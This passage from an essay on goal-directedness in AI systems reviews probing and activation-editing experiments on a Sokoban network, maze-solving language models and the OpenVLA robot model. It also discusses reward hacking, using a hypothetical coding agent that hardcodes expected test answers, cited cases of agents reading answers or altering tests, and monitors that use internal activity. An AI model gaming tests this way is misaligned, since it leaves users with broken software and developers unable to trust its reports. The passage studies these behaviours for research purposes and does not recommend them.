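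Shea concludes that being an agent involves more than representing goals and calculating how to reach them. A system also becomes more of an agent as it gets better mechanisms for keeping its goals from undermining one another. It needs these mechanisms more as its ways of choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex. The agent with the safety check probably does have both goals and is merely bad at pursuing them together. This is compatible with Shea's claim, which is about degrees of agency, not whether each goal exists. Shea also accepts that people are often incoherent.

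### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

A researcher may be able to read information from a system's activity even if the system never uses it. If changing an internal state changes behaviour in the expected way, that is better evidence that the system uses the state. To count as a directive representation in Ward's sense, the state must also keep the system heading for the same outcome by different means.

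In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that learned the game by reinforcement, with no built-in model for searching ahead. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activity as input, to predict two things for each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if at all. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board position, which suggests that the network, not the probe, worked out the moves.

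The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers gave the network more time to compute by making the player stand still for the first five steps. In some puzzles, the network dropped a blocked route and found another.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a longer one, which the network would not normally choose. Along the short route, they added the probe's pattern for never visiting a square to the network's activity. They also added its pattern for setting off down the longer route. The player then solved the puzzle by the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. Making the player push a box along a longer route worked less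 often, in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

This is good evidence of causal use. It also goes beyond the world-model theorem, which establishes only that someone could reconstruct a model from an agent's choices. But the edits changed the route and not the goal, since the player still got the boxes to their targets. A planned push might count as a small intermediate goal, because the player can reach the box by different paths. The network may have no separate state that specifies the final goal. That goal could instead depend on how the whole network turns board positions into plans.

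### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B mazes drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes got larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The model could also handle an intermediate goal: when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal square every time.

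The key also affected the model's moves in mazes without a door, where it was useless. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of these runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of what it learned about games in training. Shea's coherence mechanisms would have to suppress this kind of interference.

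Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the maze from the model's activity, with about 70 per cent of the squares correct. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on this map. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures come from inaccurate information about where things are rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This inference is plausible but not secure, because some mistaken moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, and the model's moves overall fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers attribute the better fit to their having picked a single location for the player and the goal from a blurred map.

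These results mostly show that the information can be decoded. When the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the player or the goal square was somewhere else, the model's choice of moves changed only if they did this in all layers at once. Also, a map that shows the goal square describes where the square is without directing the model to go there.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changes to a model's internal activity with changes to the reasoning it writes before each move. First they gave the model reasoning it had written for a different decision and forced it to choose a move. The move that the borrowed reasoning had led to received 60 to 67 per cent of the probability, against 13 to 17 per cent for the move the model had originally made in that situation. In another experiment,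 they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 95 per cent, the added sentence switched its choice in about 63 per cent of cases.

Changes to the model's activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues could tell how decided the model was from its activity at the end of the reasoning. When they added a pattern associated with a particular move to that activity, the model chose the move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern. Replacing all the activity in that stretch of reasoning worked more often, but still in only 21 per cent of cases.

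Internal states still matter, because written reasoning can affect a move only through the model's internal activity. A new sentence changes that activity in every layer, whereas the less successful edits changed only part of it. The contrast suggests that control over a move is spread across many layers and words, rather than concentrated where a probe can read it most easily. It is weaker evidence about goals, because both teams changed individual moves but neither got the model to seek something other than the goal square.

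### Changing what a robot does

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) came closer to editing a goal. They studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Their simulated scene allows ten tasks with the same objects, such as putting a bowl on a stove, so only the instruction determines which task the robot should do. They calculated the average difference between two tasks in the model's activity over the words of the instruction, then added it at an early layer while the robot was working on one of them. In 12 of 18 runs, the robot carried out the other task.

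The same edit had to produce different movements as the arm and the objects moved, so the edited state plausibly holds an outcome fixed while behaviour varies. But that state is also very close to the instruction, and changing it may be much like rewording the instruction. Adding fixed patterns in later layers, from 12 to 20, never redirected the robot. Edits in later layers worked only when the researchers replaced the activity for every part of each movement command, which succeeded in 15 of 18 runs at layer 24.

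"Goal" may also be too strong a word for a choice between ten learned routines. When the instruction combined objects and places in new ways, the robot sometimes did a similar task from its training instead, such as putting the bowl on the stove when told to put the cream cheese there. A stronger test would block the robot's usual movement and check whether it reached the same result another way.

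OpenVLA also illustrates how a system can contain information without using it. When told *not* to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 79 per cent of 120 runs and stalled in the rest. A classifier could detect the word "not" in the model's activity, but the word had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. This may be partly because none of the ten instructions used in the model's final training contained a negation.

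### One repair, four standards

Suppose a shop's invoicing program should make payment due 30 days after the invoice date but gets some dates wrong. The user tells an AI agent to fix the program so that every due date is right. A test file lists three invoices with their correct due dates. The agent opens the file and writes code that returns those three dates for those three invoices, without fixing the fault. All the tests pass, but the next customer's invoice has the wrong due date.

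Real agents take shortcuts like this. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes agents that read the expected answers in a test file and write code to return them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including looking up a project's own fix online and adding a file to the project's tests while acknowledging a restriction on changing them. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well without doing what its developers intended.

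If the developer trained the invoicing agent by rewarding it whenever tests passed, four standards apply to the repair:

| Standard | What it requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Correct due dates on all invoices | Failure |
| The standard used in training | Tests that pass | Success |
| The outcome that the agent's internal states favour | Unknown without further evidence | Unknown |
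| The developer's intention | A real repair, or an honest report that it could not make one | Failure |

The repair failed by the user's instruction because it did not produce correct dates. It also failed by the developer's intention, which was to build an agent that people could trust with their programs. The agent succeeded by the standard used in training, which is a reason to blame that standard. But training is over and nobody is rewarding the agent for this repair, so passing tests is its goal now only if training left it with internal states or dispositions that favour passing tests.

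The agent might instead be aiming at correct due dates but wrongly believe that the shop has only those three invoices. It would then write the same code as an agent that aimed only at passing the tests, but its false belief would have made it fail by a standard that it represents. The user could check which aim the agent has by mentioning a fourth invoice without adding a test for it. An agent that aimed at correct dates would rewrite the code, while one that aimed only at passing the tests would have no reason to. Even if the agent did miss an outcome that it represents, an enactivist would deny that this was bad for it.

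When a test contains a mistake, even an honest agent cannot both write a correct program and pass the test. For example, thirty days after 31 January is 2 March in a non-leap year, so a correct program fails a test that expects 3 March. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks with deliberately incorrect tests like this one, which it could pass only by cheating. It cheated and passed in 42 of 103 recorded attempts.

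Meek and colleagues compared the model's activity in passages where it was planning or carrying out a cheat with its activity where it declined to cheat. The difference gave them a direction, v, in the space of possible activity. They then capped how far the activity could go in that direction:

h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)v

Here h is the activity before the change, h′ is the activity after it, p is how far h extends in the direction v, and τ is the cap. If τ is 2 and p is 5, the formula subtracts 3 in the direction v. If p is 1, nothing changes. Interventions of this kind significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability. Directions from coding tasks also reduced cheating in tasks outside coding.

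This is evidence that the direction influences the decision to cheat, but it does not identify the model's goal in cheating. Someone who becomes less willing to lie in job interviews may want the job as much as before. Similarly, the cap might stop the invoicing agent from copying the answers without making it care more about correct due dates. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses pairs of ordinary sentences to find directions for the related tendencies of taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation. It tracks these directions through training that produces reward hacking. They also do not specify an outcome that the model is trying to bring about.

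### Where to look for a goal

If an agent's goal is a localised state, an inspector could in principle read it before the agent acts, and replace it if necessary. The edits to the Sokoban network and to OpenVLA's early layers give this idea some support. But the Sokoban network had only one game to play, and OpenVLA had only ten tasks to choose from. The Sokoban edits also changed the network's plans, not its final goal.

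A goal can also depend on how the model interacts with its instructions, notes, tools and surroundings. Suppose the invoicing agent works for two days and relies on its notes to resume. On the first evening it writes "get the tests to pass" and leaves out the user's request for correct dates. The next morning it pursues a different goal, although the model's parameters haven't changed. An inspector who examined only the model, before it read the notes, would miss this change, but might detect it by examining the model's activity while it was reading them.

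Reading what the agent writes is not enough either, because it can settle on a choice well before stating it. In the maze experiments of Okcu and colleagues, the model's choice of move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the model explicitly committed to a move in the text, the choice had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens. The text before that point may well have helped to produce the choice.

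Access to a model's internal activity does not always improve monitoring. Srivastava and Aqlan changed a robot's instruction mid-task and tested how well different monitors detected when it ignored the change. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a run in which the robot ignored the change above one in which it complied. Within pairs of tasks, a probe of the model's activity scored 0.88, and a monitor that used only the camera image and the instruction scored 0.87. An outside monitor might do worse with an agent that had reason to conceal what it was doing.

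For language-model agents, current evidence favours looking at the whole loop. Their internal activity contains much information about their tasks, and some edits to it change what they do. But none of these experiments isolated a state that specified the final outcome of a long, open-ended task and kept the agent working towards it by different means. Such a state may still exist, since the researchers tried only certain layers and kinds of edit. An edit that failed in all 18 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 18 per cent.

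*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish a system that only appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores and stabilises it. Researchers could test the invoicing agent by changing its notes but not the model, then changing the model's internal activity but not the notes. The most informative result would be an internal edit after which the agent tried to get due dates right instead of trying to pass tests, and kept trying even when the tests were missing or its first repair failed.

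Until someone can do that reliably, an operator should check the agent's instructions, notes and tests as well as the model. Important prohibitions should also not depend on the model's goals. For robots, Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing them outside the instruction. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to block it from changing the test files. To catch the three copied dates, someone would also have to test the program on invoices that the agent had not seen.
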